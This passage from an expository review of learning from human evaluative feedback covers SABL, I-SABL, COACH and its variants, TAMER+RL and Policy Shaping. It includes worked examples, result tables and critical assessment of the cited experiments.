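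| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Chance of silence if left is correct | Chance of silence if left is wrong | New probability that left is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 5% |
| Does both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Mostly punishes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 67% |

For the trainer who mostly rewards, the calculation is 0.25 × 0.14 = 0.035 for left and 0.25 × 0.86 = 0.215 for each of the other three directions. Dividing 0.035 by the total of 0.68 gives a 5% probability that left is correct. If the same rat comes back and the trainer rewards the dog for running up, the probability that up is correct rises from 32% to 90%.

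SABL has to be told the trainer's habits. The second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them along the way. Once explicit rewards and punishments have shown which direction is right for some rats, the algorithm can check whether silence tends to follow right or wrong moves, and apply the answer to the other rats. In effect, it gives each action a score,

α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

and picks the highest. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is positive if the trainer seems to go quiet after correct actions and negative if silence seems to follow mistakes.

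People differ in how often they respond to correct and wrong actions. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, sorted 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the wrong ones. The trainer mostly rewarded correct actions and let mistakes pass in 125 sessions, responded to both in 93, responded mainly to mistakes in six, and responded to neither in three.

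### How well it worked

In the first study with human trainers, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two algorithms that treated feedback as a number. One resembled TAMER and ignored silence, while the other resembled Cobot and counted silence as zero. The dog learned the right response to all 12 rat positions in 53% of sessions with SABL, compared with 17% and 19% with the other two.

For this first result, SABL was set to assume a trainer who responds to everything, so it learned nothing from silence. Its advantage must have come from other differences, such as treating each response as fallible evidence about the correct action. SABL also used only the trainer's last response to each action, so people could correct a mistake, while the numerical algorithms added up every response.

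The second study did test silence. All its participants came from dog-training forums. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL. The difference was statistically significant, although only 26 people finished training at least one dog. SABL also needed more steps than in the first study. Loftin and colleagues attributed this to the dog trainers being more likely to give rewards and say nothing about mistakes, which left SABL less to learn from.

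Simulations show what happens when an algorithm misjudges the trainer. The simulated trainer had in mind one of 192 possible policies for a 15-by-15 grid. Each policy had a goal and up to two kinds of obstacle to avoid. The table gives the average number of steps the learner took to identify the right policy.

| Learner | Trainer does both | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
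| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assumes both | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assumes mostly reward | 67 | 65 | Usually failed |
| SABL, assumes mostly punishment | 66 | Usually failed | 51 |

Ignoring silence made learning slow, but misreading it usually prevented learning, because the learner took silence after each mistake as approval or silence after each success as criticism. I-SABL came close to the best result with the first two trainers and was somewhat slower with the third. It needed only about 15 explicit responses from the third trainer because it learned mostly from silence. These simulated trainers followed the model's assumptions exactly, but real trainers may not.

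### Where the communication reading falls short

Reading feedback as a message explains why people give rewards that a dog can collect repeatedly by going in circles, why they keep rewarding a dog that does this, and why withdrawn praise need not mean disapproval. It is less clear what the message is. In several of Ho and colleagues' experiments, steps nearer the house earned more, whereas if reward meant only "correct", every correct step should earn about the same. This would fit the idea in *Social is special* that trainers communicate value, which rises as the dog approaches its goal, though the experiments were not designed to test that idea.

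State trainers instead use feedback to show which places are allowed. One of the policy-inferring learners in the 2019 experiments was designed for similar feedback, and considered only policies that would make sense if some tiles were good, some bad and some neutral. People trained it more slowly than the learner that considered every policy equally likely, because praise on the path at first led it to infer that the path was the goal. SABL does not model state training, so it would have to treat praise for walking the wrong way along the path as the trainer's mistake.

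Fading rewards are harder to handle because both SABL and I-SABL assume that a trainer's habits stay the same for the whole session. In the cornfield example, the dog was 90% sure that it should run up towards the rat. If the trainer is now satisfied and stops responding, but SABL still assumes a trainer who mostly rewards, one silence cuts the probability to 59% and a second cuts it to 19%, and the dog then tries another direction. I-SABL could revise its estimate of the trainer's habits, but it would still fit a single pair of numbers to someone whose habits have changed.

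The 2015 action-feedback model also leaves out what the learner has already learned, as Ho and colleagues recognized. The trainers in their study kept track of this. Their ratings of the dog's ability after each day had an average correlation above 0.9 with its true ability, and their rewards fell as the dog improved.

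## COACH, which reads feedback as a judgement of current behaviour

Trainers may reward a dog less as it improves because they judge each move against what the dog usually does, or because they are getting tired. Tiredness can explain fading praise, but not why the same move would earn praise after one history and a scolding after another. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues looked for that reversal in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, then built an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for trainers who judge moves against the learner's current behaviour.

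### The same step after different histories

The researchers recruited people online to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. A team member's thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition* (Wang, 2020), describes a two-by-five grid of tiles. The dog started on the bottom row, one tile from the left, with two green tiles between it and the yellow tile in the bottom right corner.

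Participants learned that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples of its behaviour. Bad dogs walked straight across the green tiles, and good dogs took the shortest safe route of five moves. Alright dogs also stayed off the green tiles but began with a step to the left, away from the goal, so they needed seven moves.

The dog's moves followed a script. On the first two trips it behaved according to its label, and on the third trip every dog took the alright route. After each move, the participant set a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for shocks, scolding, praise and treats, and "do nothing" at 0. The important comparison was between participants' ratings of the first move of the third trip, a step to the left that was the same for everyone.

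| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the step left | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Feedback on the previously bad dogs differed from feedback on each of the other groups (p < 0.01), while the difference between alright and good dogs could be due to chance. So a dog's earlier behaviour affected whether people rewarded or punished the same step. Such policy-dependent feedback is a problem for any algorithm that assumes a trainer has one fixed opinion of each action.

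The experiment gives weaker evidence of what people were comparing the step with. They had been told how good their dog was, and that label may have influenced them as well as the behaviour they saw. People with a bad dog also disagreed about the step. At least half gave it +24 or more, but the mean was only +9.8, so others must have punished it. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

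The dog that had always stepped left averaged −18.3 for doing so again. If people judged only improvement, it would have earned about 0, and a good dog that had got worse would have earned the harshest feedback. The unchanged dog's trainers may have been comparing its behaviour with the shortest route, which they had been asked to teach. Wang suggests another reason, that people become disappointed with a learner that performs at the same level for a long time.

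Ratings from live training also drift. *Pref-GUIDE* examined the ratings that 50 people gave while agents learned bowling and two maze games, and found that people often rated similar behaviour quite differently. *Pref-GUIDE* suggests that trainers reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. The evidence is a set of maps that place similar behaviour close together and colour it by rating, and the pattern is weaker in bowling. Such maps can't distinguish rising expectations from inattention or slow reactions. The scripted dog experiment does more to rule those out.

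### Feedback as an advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The first version of their paper explains why using an example with three actions. Suppose the actions are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the learner already behaves well everywhere else, so these values stay the same while it learns.

| What the learner usually does | State value | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
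|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer gives the middle action +5 while the learner always picks the worst action, and −5 once the learner always picks the best. Feedback changed sign in the same way in the dog experiment. TAMER cannot represent this change. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) says TAMER treats feedback as the action's value under the policy the trainer wants, so the middle action should always earn +5.

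Fading praise follows from the same subtraction. The advantage of the best action falls from +10 to 0 as the learner comes to choose it every time, so the model predicts that the trainer will stop praising it.

Textbooks on behaviour modification recommend feedback of this kind. Trainers learn to reward a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and punish it later, much as Skinner raised the line a dog's head had to reach. Letting praise fade also means nobody has to announce when training is over.

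An advantage can't make it worthwhile to go in circles, either. Because the state value is itself the weighted average of the action values, subtracting it leaves an average of exactly zero:

Σ π(s, a) A(s, a) = 0

In every state, the advantages average to zero under the learner's current policy. If a dog always walks round the loop through the garden, each move has an advantage of 0, so another lap earns nothing. Turning into the house has a positive advantage because it is better than another lap.

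The dog also gains no extra reward from a loop it has never tried. If moves have predictable results and there is no discounting, the advantage of a move is the task's own reward for it plus the change in state value, V(s′) − V(s). Over a full loop those changes sum to zero, as the bonuses of Ng and colleagues do, so the total advantage is the task's own reward for the lap.

Real trainers' feedback doesn't always match the advantage. Ho and colleagues' participants kept rewarding a dog that already behaved perfectly, even though the advantage of each correct step would have been 0. An algorithm based on the advantage therefore has to handle some feedback that doesn't reflect it.

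### From feedback to a change in policy

The controller for the prosthetic arm used a critic to calculate δ, the amount by which things went better or worse than expected. On average, δ equals the advantage of the action just taken. COACH does without the critic and uses the trainer's feedback in its place:

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, Δθ is the change to them, and α is the learning rate. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. The feedback, f, scales the change, and punishment reverses its direction. Dividing by the action's probability, π(s, a), prevents common actions from gaining an advantage just because the agent tries them more often and so gets more feedback on them.

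For example, a robot at a junction might have one adjustable preference for turning right and another for turning left. Both start at 0, so it turns each way half the time. It turns right and the trainer gives +1. If the robot uses softmax, a common way to convert preferences into probabilities, and a learning rate of 0.5, the preferences become +0.25 and −0.25, and it now turns right 62% of the time. A second +1 for turning right raises this to 71%, and the probability stays there if the trainer then stops responding.

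COACH therefore stores no predictions of the trainer's feedback. Any reward, however small, makes the action more likely. Silence changes nothing, which protects a learned behaviour when a satisfied trainer stops giving feedback. But Loftin and colleagues had found that some trainers use silence to mark mistakes, and COACH would learn nothing from those silences.

The update is a policy-gradient method, which means that it gradually changes the policy in whatever direction increases the expected return. MacGlashan and colleagues show that it reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the average feedback on each action satisfies

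E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where Q is the action's value under the agent's current policy, measured by the task the trainer has in mind. The term v(s) can be anything that doesn't depend on the action. Setting it to the state value gives the advantage, and setting it to 0 gives the action value itself.

This makes COACH tolerant of generous trainers. At the junction, the average change in the robot's preferences is the same whether the trainer gives +1 for right and −1 for left, or +4 for right and +2 for left. The second trainer never punishes, but rewarding right more than left is enough to teach the robot to prefer right. Individual updates are less reliable, because the robot sometimes becomes more likely to turn left after it has turned left.

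The proof thus depends on how feedback differs between actions under the same policy. The dog experiment measured feedback on one action after the dog had followed different policies. It shows that feedback depends on policy, but not that the gaps between people's ratings of alternative actions match what the proof requires.

To meet the condition exactly, a trainer would also have to know the agent's policy. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that people can only estimate it by watching the agent. Researchers know little about how well people do this. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that most research is about how agents can learn from people, and that few studies examine how people can tell whether their feedback improved the policy.

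### Reaction time and longer memories

For fast tasks, the researchers added two features to what they call Real-time COACH. To allow for reaction time, it applies each piece of feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, e, a fading record of how to make recent actions more likely. At each step the agent shrinks the trace and adds the latest action for which feedback could now be arriving, then uses the whole trace to update the policy:

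e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + α f e

The decay factor, λ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much of the trace remains after each step. Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the button the trainer presses can determine which one it uses. Repeated presses add up to stronger feedback.

The need for more than one trace arose in a pilot study. Wang reports that some enthusiastic trainers gave feedback so often that learning became unstable. Learning can also become unstable if trainers give only the sign of an advantage, +1 or −1, and a long trace spreads that signal over many actions.

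A likely reason is that feedback reduced to its sign no longer averages zero. Suppose a robot turns right nine times in ten and left otherwise, and the advantages are +0.20 for right and −1.80 for left, which average 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 1.80 = 0. If the trainer sends only +1 and −1, the average is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8. A long trace then credits that surplus to everything the robot did beforehand, which brings back some of the risk of adding up rewards. This could easily happen, since most trainers in these experiments have one reward key and one punishment key.

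### A test with simulated trainers

The published paper includes an experiment that its first version lacked. Simulated trainers gave feedback to an agent on an 8-by-5 grid, where it had to get from one bottom corner to the other without crossing the six cells between them. The researchers compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER under three kinds of feedback, and ran each combination 99 times.

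Task feedback was an ordinary reward function, with +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere. Action feedback gave +1 for each move that matched the best policy, along with the same +5 and −1. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage under the agent's current policy.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
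| Action | Circled to avoid finishing | Slightly the best | Learned well |
| Improvement | Struggled, and 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first, and 29% of runs never reached the goal in time | The best |

Q-learning fails with action feedback because of another positive circuit. With its discount factor of 0.99, the shortest safe route returns about 12, while going back and forth between two safe cells returns about 50. COACH used no eligibility trace in this comparison, so it credited each action only with that action's own feedback, and circling brought no extra benefit.

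Wang adds that the simulated trainer gave improvement feedback on only half of the steps. In a further comparison Wang describes, which varied how often feedback arrived, TAMER failed to converge when the trainer responded to fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH did about equally well at any rate of 30% or more.

The comparison favours COACH because improvement feedback comes from the same formula that COACH assumes. It may also be unfair to TAMER, because the update rule printed in the paper adds each new piece of feedback to the stored value, whereas Knox and Stone's rule moves the prediction towards the feedback. The simplified agent also acted at random a fifth of the time. COACH could learn from all three kinds of feedback, provided it had a trace for the first, and this is the result that depends least on these choices.

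### Training a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to move forward or backward, turn left or right, or do nothing. It used hand-designed image features to detect a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top as patches of colour at several scales. The trainer couldn't see these features. To give feedback, the trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller that could send +1, −1 or +4.

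They trained five behaviours:

- In push–pull, the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
- To hide, it backed away from a nearby ball and turned away from a distant one.
- In ball following, it went to the ball.
- In the alternating task, it went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- In cylinder navigation, it went to the cylinder after the trainer had used the ball as a lure.

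For the alternating task, the trainer first taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, turning away from one brought the other into view, so the robot kept travelling between them without memory of where it had just been.

Using an animal-training technique called luring, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, led it to the cylinder with the ball, and gave it +4 on arrival. The +4 button used a trace with λ = 0.9999. At 33 milliseconds per step, an action taken a minute earlier still received 83% of the credit, so the reward reinforced nearly everything the robot had done on the way. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action from one second earlier received only 21%. COACH also shifted all feedback back six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, to allow for the trainer's reaction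 time.

COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes, including the time spent checking that it worked. TAMER learned push–pull, hiding and ball following, but failed at the other two. It also tended to forget earlier training. After the trainer taught it about the cylinder, it lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course when it should have gone back to the ball.

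The researchers then set up a case in which TAMER reliably unlearned an action because the trainer rewarded it. They used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and they taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded this with a single press, and the robot moved forward.

This happens because TAMER treats each signal as a number to predict. Say it predicts 3 for staying still and 2.5 for moving forward. If staying still then earns a reward of only +1, a learning rate of 0.3 lowers its prediction to 3 + 0.3 × (1 − 3) = 2.4, and moving forward becomes the choice with the higher prediction. A trainer who praises less as the robot improves would cause this without meaning to. COACH doesn't compare the reward with a prediction, so any reward for staying still makes staying still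 more likely.

The study demonstrates the methods but doesn't measure how often each succeeds. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, deliberately let praise fade and varied its strength, which suits COACH. TAMER spread credit only over actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before each press, so it couldn't reinforce a whole journey, while COACH had a trace designed to do so. TAMER's failure with the lure therefore has little to do with how it interprets feedback. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes its preferences more quickly than the version in the convergence argument.

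COACH and TAMER can both fail on tasks that require longer sequences of actions. Wang compared them in simulation on five more complex tasks, such as going to the table and then to the fridge, or patrolling between the two, and neither method learned any of them. In tasks like these, the right move often depends on what the agent has already done, which can't be inferred from its current position. Wang's algorithm succeeded by building up each task from simpler ones, but it started with a list of the places involved and templates for combining them.

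Wang also reports that about a third of the feedback people gave in related experiments was wrong. Wang's algorithm is based on the assumption that people approve only of actions that fit the target behaviour. If errors were counted by the same standard, some of the feedback counted as wrong could have been praise for actions that were imperfect but still an improvement.

### Discounting and episodic COACH

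The convergence argument assumes a particular kind of feedback, which a trainer may not give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examines three kinds: the task's immediate reward for each move, a score of 1 for moves that match a target policy and 0 for others, and the advantage. According to the abstract, COACH can behave suboptimally with all three.

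Their main objection is that COACH leaves out the discount factor, γ. The policy-gradient method behind it maximizes a discounted return, so it must give less weight to updates made later in an episode. COACH gives updates the same weight at every step, as if γ were 1.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a world of five states. The agent starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, left returns 4 + 10γ and right returns 10, so left is better only when γ is above 0.6. If the trainer gives the immediate reward for each move as feedback, COACH learns to go left even when γ is 0.3 and left returns only 7.

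Episodic COACH (E-COACH), a variant of COACH, multiplies the update at step t by γᵗ. Its trace never decays within an episode, so each piece of feedback counts fully towards every earlier action. With immediate rewards, these changes make its average update equal to that of REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm.

With advantage feedback, the undecayed trace does no harm. Each action receives credit for its own advantage and those of all later actions, but the later advantages average zero, so on average only its own remains. The proof relies on the same cancellation that prevents an agent from gaining reward by repeating a loop.

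The case against the original algorithm is narrower than the abstract suggests. Shah and colleagues later say that, by MacGlashan and colleagues' argument, COACH should converge with advantage feedback. They also cite Ho and colleagues' finding that people don't typically give immediate task rewards, the kind of feedback used in the five-state example. They say that COACH learns a poor policy from policy feedback for the same reason. However, COACH did well with similar feedback in the earlier grid simulation, where it used no trace.

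E-COACH has its own weakness with policy feedback. In the proof, the target policy's return is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which assumes that the trainer's approval never stops. If the episode ends at the goal, so does the approval, and an agent can collect more by going back and forth. Because E-COACH adds up later feedback, it could get stuck in the same loop as Q-learning did in MacGlashan and colleagues' grid. In Shah and colleagues' simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, however, both E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback.

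The extra discounting could also slow learning on a robot. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every 33 milliseconds, feedback ten seconds into an episode would have about 5% of the weight of feedback at the start, so a trainer who watched for those ten seconds before responding would have little effect.

### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot depended on hand-made image features. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues used a neural network to learn from raw images in Minecraft. Their agent was in a 10-by-10 room with a gold block in the middle, and could move forward or turn left or right. One task was to reach the block, and the other was to keep walking clockwise round the edge of the room.

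Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the block consistently within a few episodes, but Deep TAMER needed a substantial amount of feedback before its behaviour changed at all. On the patrol, Deep COACH kept moving round the room while Deep TAMER stopped often. The original COACH, given the same image features, failed at both tasks. It sometimes kept repeating a single action no matter how much punishment it received.

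These results required several additions. As in Deep TAMER, the researchers trained the image-compressing part of the network in advance, using 10,000 images from random play. They also slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give the trainer time to react. They added a term to the update that kept the action probabilities close to equal, so a few signals were enough to change which action was most probable. The agent always took the most probable action, because random choices would have made its behaviour hard to judge.

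This conflicts with the advantage reading. The trainer sees an agent that always does the same thing in a given situation, while the algorithm updates a policy that is close to random. A trainer who judges an action against what the agent usually does is therefore comparing it with a different policy from the one the algorithm updates.

Deep COACH also reuses feedback. It stores up to ten steps of behaviour leading up to each signal, and learns from 16 of these recordings at a time. Since the policy has changed since then, it weights each stored action by how likely the agent is to take it now compared with when it was recorded:

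π(s, a) now / π(s, a) then

This corrects for changes in the agent's behaviour but not in the trainer's opinion, so reusing feedback saves effort only while the old judgements still hold. In the example with three actions, the trainer praises the middle one while the agent is still choosing the worst. Once the agent has found the best action, the same trainer would punish the middle one, but the stored praise still counts in its favour.

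Arumugam and colleagues saw some forgetting. Late in training, after a few updates replayed from stored experience, the agent occasionally crossed the middle of the room instead of going round the edge. It nearly always recovered after a few more updates, whereas some Deep TAMER agents never did. The researchers attribute the forgetting to the replayed updates, but they didn't test whether outdated praise was responsible.

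The amount of feedback fell as the agent improved, as the advantage reading predicts. When the agent was learning to reach the block, most of the feedback was punishment for early mistakes, whereas trainers in Knox and Stone's experiments gave more praise than punishment. But the only trainers were two of the paper's authors, who knew how the algorithm worked. They did only five runs of the first task and three of the second, and left testing with trainers unfamiliar with the algorithm to later research.

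## TAMER+RL and Policy Shaping, which combine a trainer with environment reward

COACH and TAMER learn only from the trainer, which makes sense when nobody can write a reward function for the task. In mountain car, however, an environment reward of −1 per step defines success exactly. An agent can still rock back and forth in the valley for a long time before it learns anything useful from that reward. A trainer can improve the driving within minutes, but trainers make mistakes, settle for mediocre results and eventually leave. Knox and Stone's TAMER+RL keeps the environment reward as the definition of success and uses the trainer's feedback to speed up learning.

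### Four places for the trainer's opinion

Sophie's Kitchen added the human reward to the environment reward. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining environment reward with Ĥ, TAMER's prediction of the human reward for each action. Four did well enough for a closer study two years later. In the formulas below, R is the environment reward, Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value, and β is a weight that sets the trainer's influence.

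| Method | What it changes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The reward the agent learns from | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Q augmentation | The action values, both in choosing and in learning | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Action biasing | The action values, but only in choosing | Take the action with the highest Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a) |
| Control sharing | Who chooses | With probability β (at most 1), take the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a), and otherwise choose as usual |

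Suppose Kermitbot gets −1 for every move. Early in training, it wrongly values a right turn at −12 and a left turn at −10, while the model of the trainer's feedback predicts +1 for right and −1 for left. With β = 2, action biasing gives scores of −10 for right and −12 for left, so the robot turns right. It still receives −1 for the move and can learn the turn's actual value from experience.

Reward shaping changes only the reward for turning left, from −1 to −3. The robot's action values haven't changed yet, so it turns left again, and it may need several of these penalties before it tries turning right. With control sharing at β = 0.3, it turns right 30% of the time and makes its own choice otherwise.

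Q augmentation makes the robot turn right immediately, as action biasing does, but it also adds an extra term to the error that Sarsa(λ) learns from:

β[γĤ(s′, a′) − Ĥ(s, a)]

The second part lowers the learned value of any action the trainer likes. With enough experience, this cancels the original bias, so β can stay constant. In the other three methods, β must shrink for the agent to end up following the environment reward alone. In the 2010 study, β shrank by 2% after each episode, which halves it about every 34 episodes.

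### Training first, then learning alone

The 2010 experiment used the mountain car task and the reward models of two human trainers from the earlier group of 19. One model was about average and the other was the best of the group. After the trainers had finished, Sarsa(λ) ran for 500 episodes with each model, and each method was repeated at least 30 times.

Action biasing earned the most total reward with both models, followed by control sharing. Only these two methods earned more in total than a TAMER agent that simply followed the best trainer's model. Reward shaping and Q augmentation also beat Sarsa(λ) on its own. Nearly all the methods that beat Sarsa(λ) after 500 trips were still ahead when Knox and Stone gave it 1,000, so it didn't just need more time.

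Among the other four methods, giving the agent Ĥ as an extra input made it worse than Sarsa(λ) with both models. Adding an extra action, "do what the trainer's model prefers", helped with the better model and hurt with the average one. Another method scored each state by the highest predicted human reward there and rewarded the agent for increases in that score, as in the bonuses that provably leave the best policy unchanged. It had very little effect. Knox and Stone concluded that human reward shows which action is better in a given state but gives little information about which states are better to be in. They added that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use the second kind of information.

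The agent's initial values mattered too. Sarsa(λ) alone did best when every action started at 0, which is optimistic in a task where all rewards are negative. Nearly all the combined methods did better when values started at about −120, roughly the return of a decent trip. An action that starts at 0 can only lose value when the agent tries it. The agent tries the trainer's recommended actions first, so they soon look worse than the actions the trainer would have advised against.

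In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone repeated the comparison for the four successful methods and added a second task, cart pole. The agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright, and earns +1 for every step the pole stays up. One of the two researchers trained the reward model for this task. On each task, they compared each method's total reward and final performance with those of Sarsa(λ) alone and the trainer's reward model alone.

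| Method | Mountain car | Cart pole |
|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | Won all four | Won all four |
| Control sharing | Won all four | Won all four |
| Q augmentation | Won all but total reward against the trainer's model | Won all four, by smaller margins |
| Reward shaping | Won all but total reward against the trainer's model | No significant change from Sarsa(λ) |

These results use the best value of β for each method, which a designer wouldn't know in advance. When Knox and Stone varied β, action biasing and control sharing also held up better at badly chosen values.

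Influencing the choice of action worked better than altering the reward, though the difference was clearest in cart pole, where a single person had trained the model. Knox and Stone's explanation is that designers usually add bonuses to guide exploration, but a bonus does this only indirectly, by distorting the rewards the agent learns from. Action biasing and control sharing guide exploration directly. If the trainer is wrong, the agent makes some bad moves, but it still learns the environment's actual rewards from them.

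TAMER's premise that trainers already consider an action's consequences gives another reason to prefer action biasing to reward shaping. Action biasing adds the trainer's judgement to an action value, which also covers those consequences. Reward shaping adds it to the reward at every step, so the consequences are counted repeatedly. Reward shaping can also create positive circuits, which are loops of moves that earn a net positive reward. In mountain car, where the environment gives −1 per step, a loop with an average predicted human reward of +1.5 earns 0.5 per step at β = 1, so the car does better by staying in the valley until β has shrunk.

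### Letting the trainer step in at any time

In both comparisons, the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from environment reward. Knox and Stone also built a version for a trainer who watches the agent learn and steps in when it goes wrong. A weight that shrinks on a fixed schedule doesn't suit this version because the trainer may arrive late or correct only one part of the task.

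Their solution was to make β depend on where the trainer has been active recently. The agent describes its situation by a set of features, f, each active in one region of the task. For each feature, it keeps a trace, e, between 0 and 1, which rises when the trainer gives training there and fades otherwise. The weight is

β = c × (e · f) / (sum of the features)

where c is the maximum weight and e · f multiplies each trace by its feature and adds up the results. If recent training covers the current situation almost completely, the fraction might be 0.9, and if there is little overlap it might be 0.05. With c = 100, the value for action biasing in mountain car, β would be 90 in the first case and 5 in the second. The trainer therefore has a strong say about the valley floor after correcting the car there, without affecting how it drives near the top.

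One of the researchers trained agents in both tasks, either from the start or after Sarsa(λ) had learned alone for 20 or 25 episodes. Every group did better than Sarsa(λ) alone. Even in the least clear case, control sharing in cart pole with a late start, the agents earned almost twice as much reward. But each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance, and the trainer knew exactly how the algorithm worked.

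Agents earned more reward over a whole run when training started early. Their earlier experience was still worth keeping, because after training began, agents with some experience did better than beginners in three of four comparisons and about as well in the fourth.

With control sharing, the agent switches abruptly between two policies, so good and bad moves can occur within a second of each other. This makes it hard for a live trainer to give clear feedback on either.

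### Policy Shaping: a press as a label that may be wrong

TAMER+RL still turns key presses into predicted reward, and the designer has to find a β that scales those predictions sensibly against the environment's reward. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) avoids converting feedback into reward. Its algorithm, Advise, treats each signal as a label, "right" or "wrong", for the action the agent has just taken, and allows for mistaken labels.

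Let C be the trainer's reliability, the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, and the trainer's errors are independent, then

P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and Δ = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.55, the same Δ gives only 0.60. At C = 0.5, the trainer is guessing, and the result is 0.5 whatever Δ is.

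Advise also assumes that only one action is right in each state, so praise for one counts against the others. It gives each action a weight of C^Δ × (1 − C)^D, where D is the sum of Δ over all the other actions, and scales the weights to add up to 1. The result is the trainer's policy, as far as the agent can tell. The agent combines this with its own policy by multiplying the two:

π(s, a) ∝ π_agent(s, a) × π_trainer(s, a)

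The agent gets its own probabilities from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each action instead of a single estimate. The agent draws many samples from these ranges and counts how often each action comes out best.

Suppose the agent's experience gives turning left a probability of 70%, but the trainer has praised turning right twice. With C = 0.8, the trainer's policy gives right 0.94 and left 0.06. Multiplying the two policies gives 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.28 for right and 0.70 × 0.06 = 0.04 for left, so the agent turns right 87% of the time. If experience had given left a probability of 99%, the same praise would raise the probability of turning right only to 14%. The trainer's influence therefore fades as the agent becomes confident, without any schedule for shrinking β.

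### Rare and unreliable labels

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer so they could control how often it gave labels and how often the labels were correct. They used small versions of Pac-Man, with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger, with two cars and two water hazards. The scores below show how much the trainer added to the agent's total reward over 300 games, as a share of the maximum possible. A score of 0 means no benefit over Bayesian Q-learning alone, and a negative score means the trainer lowered the total.

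| Labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 10% of actions, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 50% of actions, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
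| Every action, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

(Judging by the paper's text, its own table gives the settings for the 10% and 55% conditions the wrong way round.)

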